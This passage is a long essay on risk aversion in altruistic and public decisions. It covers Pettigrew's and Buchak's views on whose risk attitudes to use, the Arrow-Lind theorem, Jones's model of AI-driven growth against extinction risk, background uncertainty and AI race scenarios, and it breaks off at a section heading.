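Imagine eight climbers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader reaches a dangerous section where a fall would badly injure them all, and changing weather forces her to decide whether to go on before she can consult the others. All eight agree about the odds, how much they want to reach the summit and how bad an injury would be. But she knows that five would go on and three would turn back, because they have different attitudes to risk. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that decisions for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members.

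Buchak's principle of defaulting to the most cautious reasonable attitude goes further. Mogensen describes one of Buchak's examples, in which an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. If we don't know how the acquaintance feels about risk, it seems we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

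Pettigrew thinks this principle is too strict. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would refuse a risk, they could hardly blame us for taking it. A government may also build nuclear power stations even if its most cautious citizens reasonably object. Pettigrew suggests averaging the risk functions of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the cautious. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, the average might favour the Quiet End Foundation.

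But averaging makes this conclusion hard to reach. An option's risk-weighted value under an average of several risk functions is the average of its values under each function. In the table, giving to the Happy Future Fund loses 8.9 million units for someone with r(p) = p¹·⁵ but gains 1,001 million for someone who is risk-neutral. If risk-neutral people get just 1% of the weight and everyone else has r(p) = p¹·⁵, giving to the Fund is still a gain on average. Pettigrew's argument would be stronger under Buchak's stricter principle. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks it can be reasonable to care about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half. With r(p) = p¹·⁵, the ratio is less than two.

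It is also unclear why a utilitarian should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral utilitarian leading the climbers could say that the climbers' attitudes matter only if ignoring them makes someone worse off. Mogensen objects that the case for respecting these attitudes comes from contractualism, the view that we must be able to justify our actions to everyone they affect.

Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that utilitarianism ranks outcomes but doesn't determine how to choose when we're uncertain. Suppose we must gamble on the stock market on behalf of Asa and Bea. Asa thinks shares have a 50% chance of rising, Bea thinks they have a 25% chance, and both views are reasonable. Facts about welfare don't determine which probability to use, so we might look for one that we can justify to both of them. Pettigrew thinks we can choose an attitude to risk in the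 same way, without valuing anything besides welfare.

This has the awkward result that a utilitarian who follows Pettigrew must sometimes choose an option that everyone affected likes less. Suppose Asa and Bea can each have 2 units for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 5 units and the other nothing. If both have r(p) = p², each values the coin toss at 1.25 and prefers the certain 2. But the coin toss always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so the utilitarian must choose it. Pettigrew accepts this, arguing that we mainly have to justify to Asa and Bea the attitude to risk we used, and that each of them was considering only their own welfare.

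Mogensen finds this unconvincing. The coin toss would have been chosen whatever Asa's and Bea's attitudes were, so appealing to those attitudes does little to justify it to them. And if no reasonable attitude to risk is better than another for promoting good outcomes, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer the attitudes of the people affected. This seems right. Pettigrew's argument depends on a moral principle about respecting other people, which not all utilitarians will accept.

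### People who may never exist

Mogensen suggests adding up each person's risk-weighted prospects, which would favour the certain 2 units for Asa and Bea. If we extended this method to choices that affect who will exist by counting only the people who are certain to exist, we would leave out nearly everyone in the long futures. We could instead say that people who never exist have a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds that as hard to believe as the idea that logic has a temperature.

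A more promising method is to calculate each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, and then apply the risk function again across the possible populations. Mogensen credits Timothy Luke Williamson with an example that shows what goes wrong. There are three equally likely states, everyone has r(p) = p², and two options differ only in whether Csaba exists in state 3:

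| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, option G | 0 | 0 | Doesn't exist |
| Csaba, option H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Option H adds a life worth living and makes nobody worse off. But under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the method treats these states as a single event. Given that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba's prospect is worth 0.25. The event is therefore worth 5.25, although total welfare is 10 in state 2 and 11 in state 3. Option H scores 4.56 and option G scores 6.67.

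Pettigrew's method avoids this problem because it applies the risk function only to total welfare. It can therefore compare extinction with survival, but it can also override the wishes of everyone whose attitudes it uses. Mogensen knows of no method that respects those wishes and still gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

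## Bets that put most of civilization's value at stake

Governments make much larger bets than donors do, and economists have long disagreed about how cautious governments should be. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued for near risk neutrality in a way that closely resembles the smallness argument. They concluded that if the public bears a project's risk, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments". Their reason was that a government divides the risk among a very large number of people (Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*).

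Suppose a project's result has a standard deviation σ of $1 billion, and 100 million taxpayers share it equally, so that each bears a standard deviation of $10. If each earns $50,000 and has a relative risk aversion of 2, the Arrow-Pratt formula gives a risk premium of a fifth of a cent per person, or $200,000 for the whole country. With n taxpayers, the total is

n × ½ × A × (σ/n)² = ½ × A × σ²/n

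which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The theorem assumes that the project's returns are unrelated to taxpayers' other income, and that each taxpayer's share of the project becomes negligible as the number of taxpayers grows.

According to the textbook chapter *The Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Arrow and Lind met the independence condition by assuming that the government pays all the costs, collects all the benefits and shares out the difference in untaxed lump sums. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow Lind Theorem*, call independence unrealistic. A toll road, for example, earns most when the economy is booming, so its value includes a covariance term like the one for donors who all hold the same shares. Dividing the road's returns among more taxpayers doesn't remove that term.

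The condition about shares is really a condition about size. In terms of relative risk aversion γ, the total premium is

½ × γ × σ × (σ ÷ national income)

In the example, σ is one five-thousandth of national income, so the premium is one five-thousandth of σ. If σ were a fifth of national income, each taxpayer would bear a risk equal to a fifth of their income, no matter how many taxpayers there were.

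Governments might also ignore risk because the successes and failures of their many projects average out. *Discount Rates for Public Investment Under Uncertainty* attributes this argument to the economists Paul Samuelson and William Vickrey. A civilization-scale bet is a choice whose possible outcomes differ by a large share of all the value at stake for humanity. An actor could be nearly risk-neutral about such a bet for either of these reasons only if it could divide the bet among many people or pool it with many other bets.

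### Risks that everyone bears in full

Some risks don't get smaller for each person when more people share them. If a country's population doubles, each person pays half as much for a dam, but a hotter climate affects each of them as much as before. Suppose a change in the climate is equally likely to make every taxpayer in the example $1,000 better or worse off. The risk premium is then $20 per taxpayer, or $2 billion for the country, and the total doubles if the population does.

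Chichilnisky and Heal's *Global Environmental Risks* (1993) describes how peasants in medieval England held many scattered strips of land, so that one flood or frost would be unlikely to ruin all their crops. It contrasts this with climate change, which is global. Extinction is the extreme case, because everyone would lose everything at once.

### Projects too large for a straight line

Economists call a project marginal if it is small enough to leave the rest of the economy almost unchanged. The standard evaluation method multiplies a project's costs and benefits in each year by the value of an extra dollar that year, which assumes the project doesn't change that value. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, call a project non-marginal if it is too large for this straight-line approximation. With logarithmic utility, for example,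 the standard method overstates the benefit of a one-off 10% rise in consumption by about 5%.

One of their cases is the Nam Theun II hydroelectric dam in Laos. During construction its annual net cost reached about $240 million, roughly a tenth of the country's consumption. They find that the standard method can get the sign of the dam's value wrong, but only if relative risk aversion is between about 3 and 3.75.

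The errors are larger for a global project to hold carbon dioxide at 1.5 times its pre-industrial level. With a relative risk aversion of only 0.5, the standard method undervalues the project by about $25 trillion, or 30%. Much of this gap comes from expressing the benefits as a single payment to people alive today. The payment would have to exceed a year's world output, and recipients would value the last dollars less than the first, so it takes more money to match the project. With logarithmic utility, the standard method can give the project a negative value when its true value is positive, although Dietz and Hepburn warn against relying on such small differences.

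These calculations leave out uncertainty about future consumption. The errors arise simply because the project is large and the curve bends.

### Averting one catastrophe changes the value of averting another

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that large projects can't be judged one at a time. In its simplest case, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. Without any prevention, consumption today is 1. Relative risk aversion is 2, so welfare is −1/c today plus −1/c later, where c is consumption at each date.

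| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society should prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though each seems worth preventing when considered separately, since society would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avoid it. After paying to prevent one, society is poorer today and expects to be richer later, so it would give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the other. Preventing the first is worthwhile only because there is the threat of a second. If society had faced just one catastrophe to begin with, it would also have paid at most 33%, and should have let it happen.

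Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. Suppose society faces many minor catastrophes and would give up as much as 2% of consumption to prevent any one of them, while preventing each costs 1.5%. Martin and Pindyck calculate that society should stop after preventing 17 if relative risk aversion is 2, and after 6 if it is 4. With logarithmic utility, society can judge each catastrophe separately in their model, because the damage and the cost of prevention are fixed proportions of consumption.

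### When the bet is most of the background

These economists apply the curve to consumption, but a concave valuation of total value behaves similarly. Suppose total value is 100, the valuation is logarithmic, and a state is offered an even chance of losing 40 or gaining 60. The state should refuse, but if an earlier success had raised total value to 200, it should accept the same bet. A donor's bets change total value too little to affect whether the donor should accept the next one.

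The approximation behind the smallness argument also becomes inaccurate for bets this large. For an even chance of gaining or losing half of total value, the Arrow-Pratt formula gives a logarithmic altruist a risk premium of 12.5% of total value, while the exact figure is 13.4%. For a bet of nine-tenths of total value, the formula gives 40.5% and the exact figure is 56.4%. Caution is a small correction to expected value for gambles well below the crossing point at a tenth of total value, but not at these stakes.

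Background uncertainty also helps much less. Under the dominance theorem in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, if a bet offers an even chance of losing 20% of total value or gaining 22%, a Laplace background would need a standard deviation of more than three times total value to guarantee that every valuation that respects dominance favours the bet. Uncertainty about humanity's future can't provide that background, because a bet on civilization changes that future. If humanity dies out, it no longer matters how good the following centuries might have been. Only value that the bet can't affect can serve as background, such as the welfare of past people or whatever value exists beyond Earth.

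### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In the main model of economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If people are still alive when society stops using the AI, they keep their higher consumption forever. Jones describes the risk figures as made up for illustration.

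The decision depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. For Americans today Jones puts the ratio at about 6, with a year of life worth $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000. Running the AI for another year therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, in expected lost life, and gains 10%. Society should keep going until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and the ratio rises, but how fast it rises depends on the curvature of their utility:

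| Relative risk aversion | Consumption multiplies by | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the AI carries a 2% annual risk, its cost is 12% of consumption from the start, and society shouldn't use it at all under any of these assumptions.

In a set of slides, Jones (2025) explains the effect of curvature by pointing out that rich people don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have. If relative risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. In a second version of the model, where the risk is a single event, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1% if relative risk aversion is 2, and 2.6% if it is 3.

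The size of the population does not affect these results, because doubling it doubles both the number of people who gain from growth and the number who die if the bet fails. Arrow and Lind's argument therefore does not apply here.

### Adding caution about the total

Jones's planner maximizes expected total welfare in every row, and so is risk-neutral about total value. The 33% and 2% figures differ because of the curvature, which describes how much people gain from consumption. As with donors' money, this curvature is separate from attitudes to risk about total value, so the two figures don't represent what a bold society and a cautious one would accept.

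We can make the model's valuation concave by taking the square root of total welfare, with extinction counting as zero. In the main model, this halves the value of growth relative to survival. Society should then stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times as much, so society should never start, even if utility from consumption is logarithmic. If we took the logarithm of total welfare instead, no chance of extinction would be acceptable, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

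In the single-risk version, the square root roughly halves the acceptable risk. The table below gives Jones's results, followed by the corresponding figures for the square root. Using AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and, in the last two columns, also lowers the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Relative risk aversion over consumption | Faster growth, risk-neutral about the total | Faster growth, square root | Growth and longer lives, risk-neutral | Growth and longer lives, square root |
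|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 19% | 57% | 35% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 29% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 26.5% | 14% |

The worst outcome here is worth zero, as it was in the ferry example, so Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² again gives the same results as the square root.

Longer lives make a large difference because they aren't subject to the diminishing returns to consumption. Jones's planner counts a death from cancer the same as a death caused by AI, so it compares the total chances of dying. Jones notes that this planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse. Valuing the total concavely supports that view. If value is the square root of the total, a 10% chance of losing everyone is as bad as losing 19% of the population for certain.

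### How long can society wait?

In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. With infinite consumption and a relative risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on death rates, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

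This surprising result depends on the assumption that a society which refuses the AI keeps today's death rate forever, so every future generation loses the longer lives. Suppose humanity will last 10,000 years and AI would double the welfare of each year. A risk-neutral planner who must use AI now or never should accept any risk below 50%. But if waiting 100 years would make AI completely safe, the planner would lose only 100 of the 10,000 years of improvement by waiting, and should accept a risk of at most 0.5% to have AI immediately.

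Jones acknowledges that delay may be best if it lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends the model, considers pauses explicitly. The original code contained an error, and in a corrected version released in August 2025, pausing is optimal under some assumptions.

Society can also pay to make the bet safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP each year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

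The $100,000 figure comes from applying a price for small risks to a very large payment, the kind of straight-line calculation that Dietz and Hepburn warn about. People who gave up that much would value each remaining dollar more. Jones's full model accounts for this and still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations count for nothing. This case for spending a lot on safety doesn't depend on risk aversion about total value.

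### Does the long run justify the bet?

An actor that can't divide a civilization-scale bet might still hope that many such bets will average out. Zhao offers the most careful version of this defence. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and another is certain to save 400. A cautious official might choose the certain response. But over 100 independent decisions like this, there is only a 2.8% chance that always taking the risk will save no more people than always playing safe.

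Suppose each risky choice saves 100 more people on average than the safe one, with a standard deviation of 500. Over 100 choices, the average advantage is 10,000 people and the standard deviation is 5,000. Over 10,000 choices, the average advantage is a million and the standard deviation is 50,000. The advantage grows with the number of choices, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The choices needn't be identical. Zhao cites a theorem that covers long series of different choices for all but extraordinarily cautious expected utility maximizers.

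This shows only that the official should want a policy of taking the risks. Zhao gets from the policy to a single decision by arguing that we should plan our whole series of choices and stick to the plan, or follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. An official who agrees that the policy is best but chooses the safe option every time will end up making the series of choices they wanted to avoid.

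Zhao's argument requires the risks to be independent and excludes a decision whose stakes are far larger than those of all the others. Suppose the official also has to choose between saving 400,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million or nobody. This gamble has a standard deviation of 500,000. The 100 smaller gambles together add only 0.01% to its variance, so they do almost nothing to average it out. Zhao accepts that in such cases the argument doesn't require anyone to maximize expected value.

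A bet that can end civilization is a harder case, because losing it also prevents all later bets. Suppose total value starts at 100, and each bet has a 90% chance of raising it by 20% and a 10% chance of reducing it to zero for good. Each bet raises expected value by 8%. The last column below gives the guaranteed total that is exactly as good as the whole series under the square-root valuation.

| Number of bets | Chance of survival | Total value if humanity survives | Expected total value | Equivalent certain total, square root |
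|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 120 | 108 | 97 |
| 10 | 35% | 619 | 216 | 75 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 910,000 | 4,690 | 24 |

Unlike the disease gamble, which becomes more attractive to a cautious official when repeated, this one becomes less attractive. After 50 bets, expected value is 47 times as high as at the start, but all of it comes from the one case in 200 where humanity survives. Further bets can't make up for a loss, because humanity would be extinct. Zhao's appeal to a rule for everyone could help only if many separate civilizations faced similar choices with independent results.

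A risk-neutral altruist can still accept every one of these bets, but needs a reason for risk neutrality other than the smallness argument. If we judge choices by the series they belong to, as Zhao does, the long run can even be a reason for caution. For example, a state might regularly accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction in return for a 0.15% rise in total value. Each bet looks minor and has a positive expected value. But after a thousand of them, humanity has a 63% chance of being extinct, and under the square-root valuation the whole policy is as bad as losing about 40% of total value for certain.

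## Whether civilization is itself small

In these bets on civilization, humanity's future made up most or all of total value. A defender of risk neutrality can object that total value covers everything, including the animals that lived before us, people who have died, and whatever lives in other galaxies. If all of that is worth far more than our future, even a bet on civilization is small relative to total value, and the smallness argument applies to it.

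How much else would there have to be? Let everything humanity stakes be worth 1 unit, and suppose a bet offers an even chance of losing that unit or gaining 1.1. Let W be total value without the bet, including the unit at stake. An altruist with a logarithmic valuation accepts if

(W − 1)(W + 1.1) > W²

which simplifies to W > 11. The rest of the world must therefore be worth more than ten times what humanity stakes. The threshold changes with the prize and with the curvature of the valuation:

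| Prize for each unit staked | Total needed, square root | Total needed, logarithm | Total needed, relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.01 | 50.5 | 101 | 202 |

A risk-weighted valuation of the bet depends on how uncertain the rest of total value is, as in the ferry case. The bet with the 1.1 prize has a tenth of the ferry's stakes, so it needs a tenth of the background uncertainty to be acceptable. An agent with r(p) = p² accepts once the standard deviation of an independent, normal background exceeds about 6 units, and a Laplace background of about 16 makes accepting stochastically dominant.

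### What else there is to count

Tarsney uses a story to explain how distant galaxies can affect a choice that can't affect them, odd as that seems. Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, can have 100 more years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a magic box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, which could easily run to tens of thousands, the long shot gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 happy years. An altruist who cares about total value is in the same position, because the unknown value in the rest of the universe is added to the outcome of their choice just as the box's years are added to Methuselah's.

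To show how uncertain the contents of that box are, Tarsney multiplies the number of galaxies by the stars in each, the populations of morally important beings per star, the generations each population lasts and the individuals in each generation. Tarsney then multiplies the result by average welfare, which could be positive or negative. The number of galaxies is especially uncertain because nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe. Under one prior cosmologists have proposed for a finite universe, the chance that the universe exceeds a given large volume falls only a hundredfold when that volume is made a thousand times larger.

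Life on Earth is easier to estimate. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give deliberately low figures for past populations. They also calculate that about 10¹⁷ people will live in the next billion years if humanity keeps its present numbers. The last column compares each past population with those future people.

| Past population | Number | Compared with 10¹⁷ future people |
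|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10¹¹ | One millionth |
| Mammals, weighted by lifespan and brain cells | 10¹³ | One ten-thousandth |
| Mammals, each counting as a fiftieth of a person | 10¹⁶ | About a tenth |
| Mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 6.6 times |
| Vertebrates, counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 5,000 times |

Only the last row passes the threshold of ten, and the figures are numbers of animals, not amounts of value. Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of small, short-lived animals is probably close to zero and may be negative. The past could therefore add little to total value, or it could make the total negative, and a logarithmic valuation isn't defined for negative totals.

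The uncertainty helps the argument more than the size does. Suppose we can estimate an average vertebrate's lifetime welfare only to within a ten-thousandth of a good human life. The value of all past vertebrates is then uncertain by about 5 × 10¹⁶ human lives. That is five million times the number of people alive today, so even a policy affecting everyone alive could count as small. But a bet on the whole future has 10¹⁷ lives at stake, and the agent with r(p) = p² needs the uncertainty to be six times the stakes, when it is only half of them.

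Tarsney and Thomas cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could contain 10⁵² lives if we settle other galaxies. Past animal life is negligible by comparison, so only life elsewhere could make our future small. There is room for it, since the part of the universe we could ever reach contains about 20 billion galaxies and the whole universe is at least 154 times as large. If civilizations like ours arise independently in many places, about 99% of them are beyond our reach. Even if the universe is only 154 times as large as our reachable region, one civilization for every 14 regions of that size would mean ten others of similar value to ours. But Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilizations "entirely speculative".

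Our future may also have no definite size to compare with theirs. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, models it as isolated settlements that found new settlements or die out. Extremely good and extremely bad futures are unlikely in this model, but not unlikely enough for the future to have an expected value. No fixed background could then be ten times as large as our effect in every outcome. Expected value alone couldn't rank our options either, so risk-neutral altruists have this problem too.

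### Theories on which value doesn't add up

So far, we have assumed that total value is a sum, but some theories deny this. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. An average utilitarian may doubt that a larger future is much better than a smaller one.

Tarsney and Thomas show that a large enough background removes much of this disagreement. Suppose N beings with average welfare z exist whatever we do, and we can add n people with welfare w. The average rises by

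n(w − z) ÷ (N + n)

If N is much larger than n, this is nearly n(w − z)/N, so adding twice as many people does almost exactly twice as much good. The theory then behaves like one that subtracts z from each person's welfare and adds up the results. The curve looks straight because each choice covers only a small part of it, as with a concave valuation of the total.

They test this on the question of how much the present generation should give up to avoid a catastrophe that would prevent the existence of 10¹⁷ future people. They assume 10¹⁰ people today with welfare 1, future people with welfare 2, a background average of 0 and a 50% chance of catastrophe. Under average utilitarianism, cutting that chance by one in a billion is worth the following sacrifice:

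| Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% |

The last figure is the same as under the corresponding additive theory. With a background of 10¹³, preventing the catastrophe matters far more than it would without a background, but the figure would hardly change if the future population were ten times as large. The theories fully agree only if the background is much larger than the future at stake, which the smallness argument also requires.

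### Other civilizations with the same choice

If there are other civilizations, some may face choices like ours. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should consider what a choice is evidence for, as well as what it causes. An agent who takes a risk has evidence that similar agents elsewhere take similar risks. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that such an agent can't, in practice, be risk-averse about doing good.

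Suppose many crews face the ferry problem, all choose alike, and their helicopters succeed or fail independently. If only the passengers count, crews who value the total number saved by its square root should send the helicopters when there are at least seven ferries. Crews with r(p) = p² should do so once there are about 140 ferries. With enough ferries, the helicopters are almost certain to save more people in total.

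For any finite number of agents, some valuations remain cautious, including those with constant absolute risk aversion. But several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many agents like us. To compare infinite worlds, Wilkinson adds up the differences in value within larger and larger regions. The option with the higher expected value is then certain to lead to the better world, so any valuation that respects dominance must favour it. This result still holds if a minority of agents tend to make the opposite choice.

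Wilkinson's earlier paper, *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2021), defended caution against the usual long-run arguments. Unlike those arguments, the evidential argument doesn't require one agent to face a long series of choices. It also supplies the many separate civilizations that Zhao's long-run argument would need. Under the square-root valuation, a single civilization should decline the bet with a 90% chance of raising total value from 100 to 120 and a 10% chance of extinction. But if a million civilizations take the bet independently, they are almost certain to average about 108 units each, so under the same valuation they should take it.

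Someone who thinks that only the effects of a choice matter can ignore all this. But MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that altruists who are unsure which theory is right should hedge by following the evidential theory, even if they think it is considerably less likely to be true. This is because much more can be at stake if a choice is evidence about what many others will do.

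### Facts that every civilization shares

Both the background argument and the evidential one can fail if results are not independent. Wilkinson allows correlation between the results of different agents' choices, provided it fades towards zero with distance. That is plausible for accidents such as bad weather, but not for laws of nature. If a bet depends on whether anyone can control a certain powerful technology, the answer may be the same in every galaxy. In that case, a million civilizations that take the 90% bet all win or all go extinct, and taking the bet is again worse than declining it under the square-root valuation. Evidential reasoning increases the danger here, because one civilization's choice is evidence that all the others are taking the same gamble.

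Shared facts are also a problem for people who reject evidential reasoning. Suppose civilizations are equally likely to be durable or fragile, total value is three times as high if they are durable, and our bet wins only in that case. A logarithmic altruist demands a prize of more than 3 units for each unit staked, as with the bet that won only in the good world, however far total value exceeds 11. Other shared facts could have similar effects. For example, whether fish are conscious affects the value of both the past and any future that contains fish.

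A defender can reply that even if we knew all these facts, plenty of uncertainty would remain, since we still wouldn't know how large the universe is. This is a good reply for a bet that depends on a local accident, such as whether a particular asteroid hits Earth, but it doesn't work if the same facts largely determine both the bet's result and the background's value. Tarsney's definition of the background already excludes anything correlated with the bet, so the relevant background may be much narrower than our uncertainty about the universe suggests.

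### What if we are alone?

An altruist might think that the universe is probably full of valuable life but allow some chance that nothing outside humanity's stake has any value. If they value outcomes logarithmically, they will accept no risk of losing everything, so that chance, however small, is enough for them to refuse the earlier bet, with its even chance of losing 1 unit or gaining 1.1.

The square-root valuation is less extreme, but accepting the bet still requires near certainty that we are not alone. Accepting lowers expected utility by about 0.275 if we are alone, whereas it raises it by at most 0.0041 if we are not, when total value is about 17 units. The altruist should therefore refuse if the chance of being alone is more than about 1.5%, whatever total value would be otherwise. If the alternative is a universe worth a million units, a chance of about one in 11,000 is enough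 to refuse. A richer universe makes the bet safer, but winning also adds less utility there, while the loss if we are alone stays the same.

The agent with r(p) = p² tolerates a much higher chance that we are alone. If the background is very uncertain whenever we are not alone, this agent accepts the bet unless that chance exceeds about 31%. Speculation about life elsewhere can therefore support near risk neutrality for someone whose caution comes from how they weight probabilities, but it gives much weaker support for someone with a concave valuation.

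### Counting only humanity

People who think ancient animals and distant aliens are irrelevant to our decisions could exclude them by counting only what we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world better as a whole, and that it can set people with the same values against each other.

In their example, Ada and Ben both want to raise average welfare but count only lives that are not yet over. Ada first creates either a person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will live later. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Ada makes the first choice, Ben will create the one person, for an average of 3 by Ada's count. If Ada creates the unhappy person, Ben will create the three people to dilute the misery, and the average will be 3.5. So Ada creates the unhappy person,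 although both of them would have preferred the person with welfare 0 followed by the three happy people. (The names are added here for clarity.)

Tarsney and Thomas also point out that most choices barely affect the number and welfare of wild animals over the next century, so the background is large even counting only future lives. That is true of buying bed nets, but not necessarily of a bet that could end civilization.

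These replies don't apply to someone who counts every human life, past and future, and nothing else. Such a person has to deny that animals and aliens matter, which many people will find hard to accept, but they don't make Ada and Ben's mistake. For them, the background is the 10¹¹ people who have already lived, about a millionth of the 10¹⁷ who might follow. If their valuation is concave, they should be as cautious about bets on civilization as if there were no background.

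## How far labs, governments and coalitions can shift the risk of AI catastrophe

An AI company or a government can change humanity's prospects far more than a donor can. How much more depends on its rivals, who may take the same risks whatever it does. The size of its bet is its probability shift: the change in the chance of a catastrophe that one actor's choice makes, once we count how others respond. For a choice between carrying on and adopting a new policy, the shift is

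Δ = P(catastrophe if the actor carries on) − P(catastrophe if it adopts the policy)

A positive shift means the policy makes the world safer. Both probabilities have to account for everything competitors, customers and other governments would do in response.

The amount by which an actor can shift total risk is easy to confuse with the risk from its own system or with the total itself. Suppose one company's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, all other companies' systems together have a 60% chance, and these risks are independent. Total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 64%. If the company closes and nothing else changes, total risk falls to 60%, a shift of 4 percentage points. If its staff and customers move to rivals and increase the rivals' combined risk to 65%, closing the company raises total risk by 1 percentage point.

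Small shifts in the risk of AI catastrophe matter. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, changing its probability by a tenth of a percentage point changes expected deaths by eight million, without counting future generations. The figure depends on the definition of catastrophe, since an AI could take power without killing everyone. Risk aversion about total value can still matter when the shift is tiny, because the shift moves probability between worlds that differ greatly in value.

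### A race between two countries

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams that could each skimp on safety to finish first. They found that more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about everyone's progress can all raise the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on a race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at each moment is

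(danger of running systems at the current level + danger of training stronger ones) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore helps mainly by allowing more safety research before the most dangerous stage. It also has a cost, because each month spent running powerful systems carries some risk.

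Several of these figures come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Gan stresses that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe when the leader adopts various policies and the follower keeps racing. In the middle column, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. In the last column, the follower continues until it finishes too.

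| Leader's policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and use all computing power to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Use 5% of computing power to improve AI and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Use 25% for safety without slowing down | 57% | 99% |
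| Keep monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The ceiling on monthly risk shows that an actor's own risk can be a poor guide to total risk. If we ignore the follower, the ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's systems from 75% to 65%. With the follower racing, it raises total risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most in the late stages, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge. As a result, the follower's contribution to total risk rises from 13 points to 47.

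The effect of a pause also differs greatly between the two columns. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers the risk by 51 points if the leader's success would protect everyone, and by only 5 if it wouldn't.

### What one lab can change

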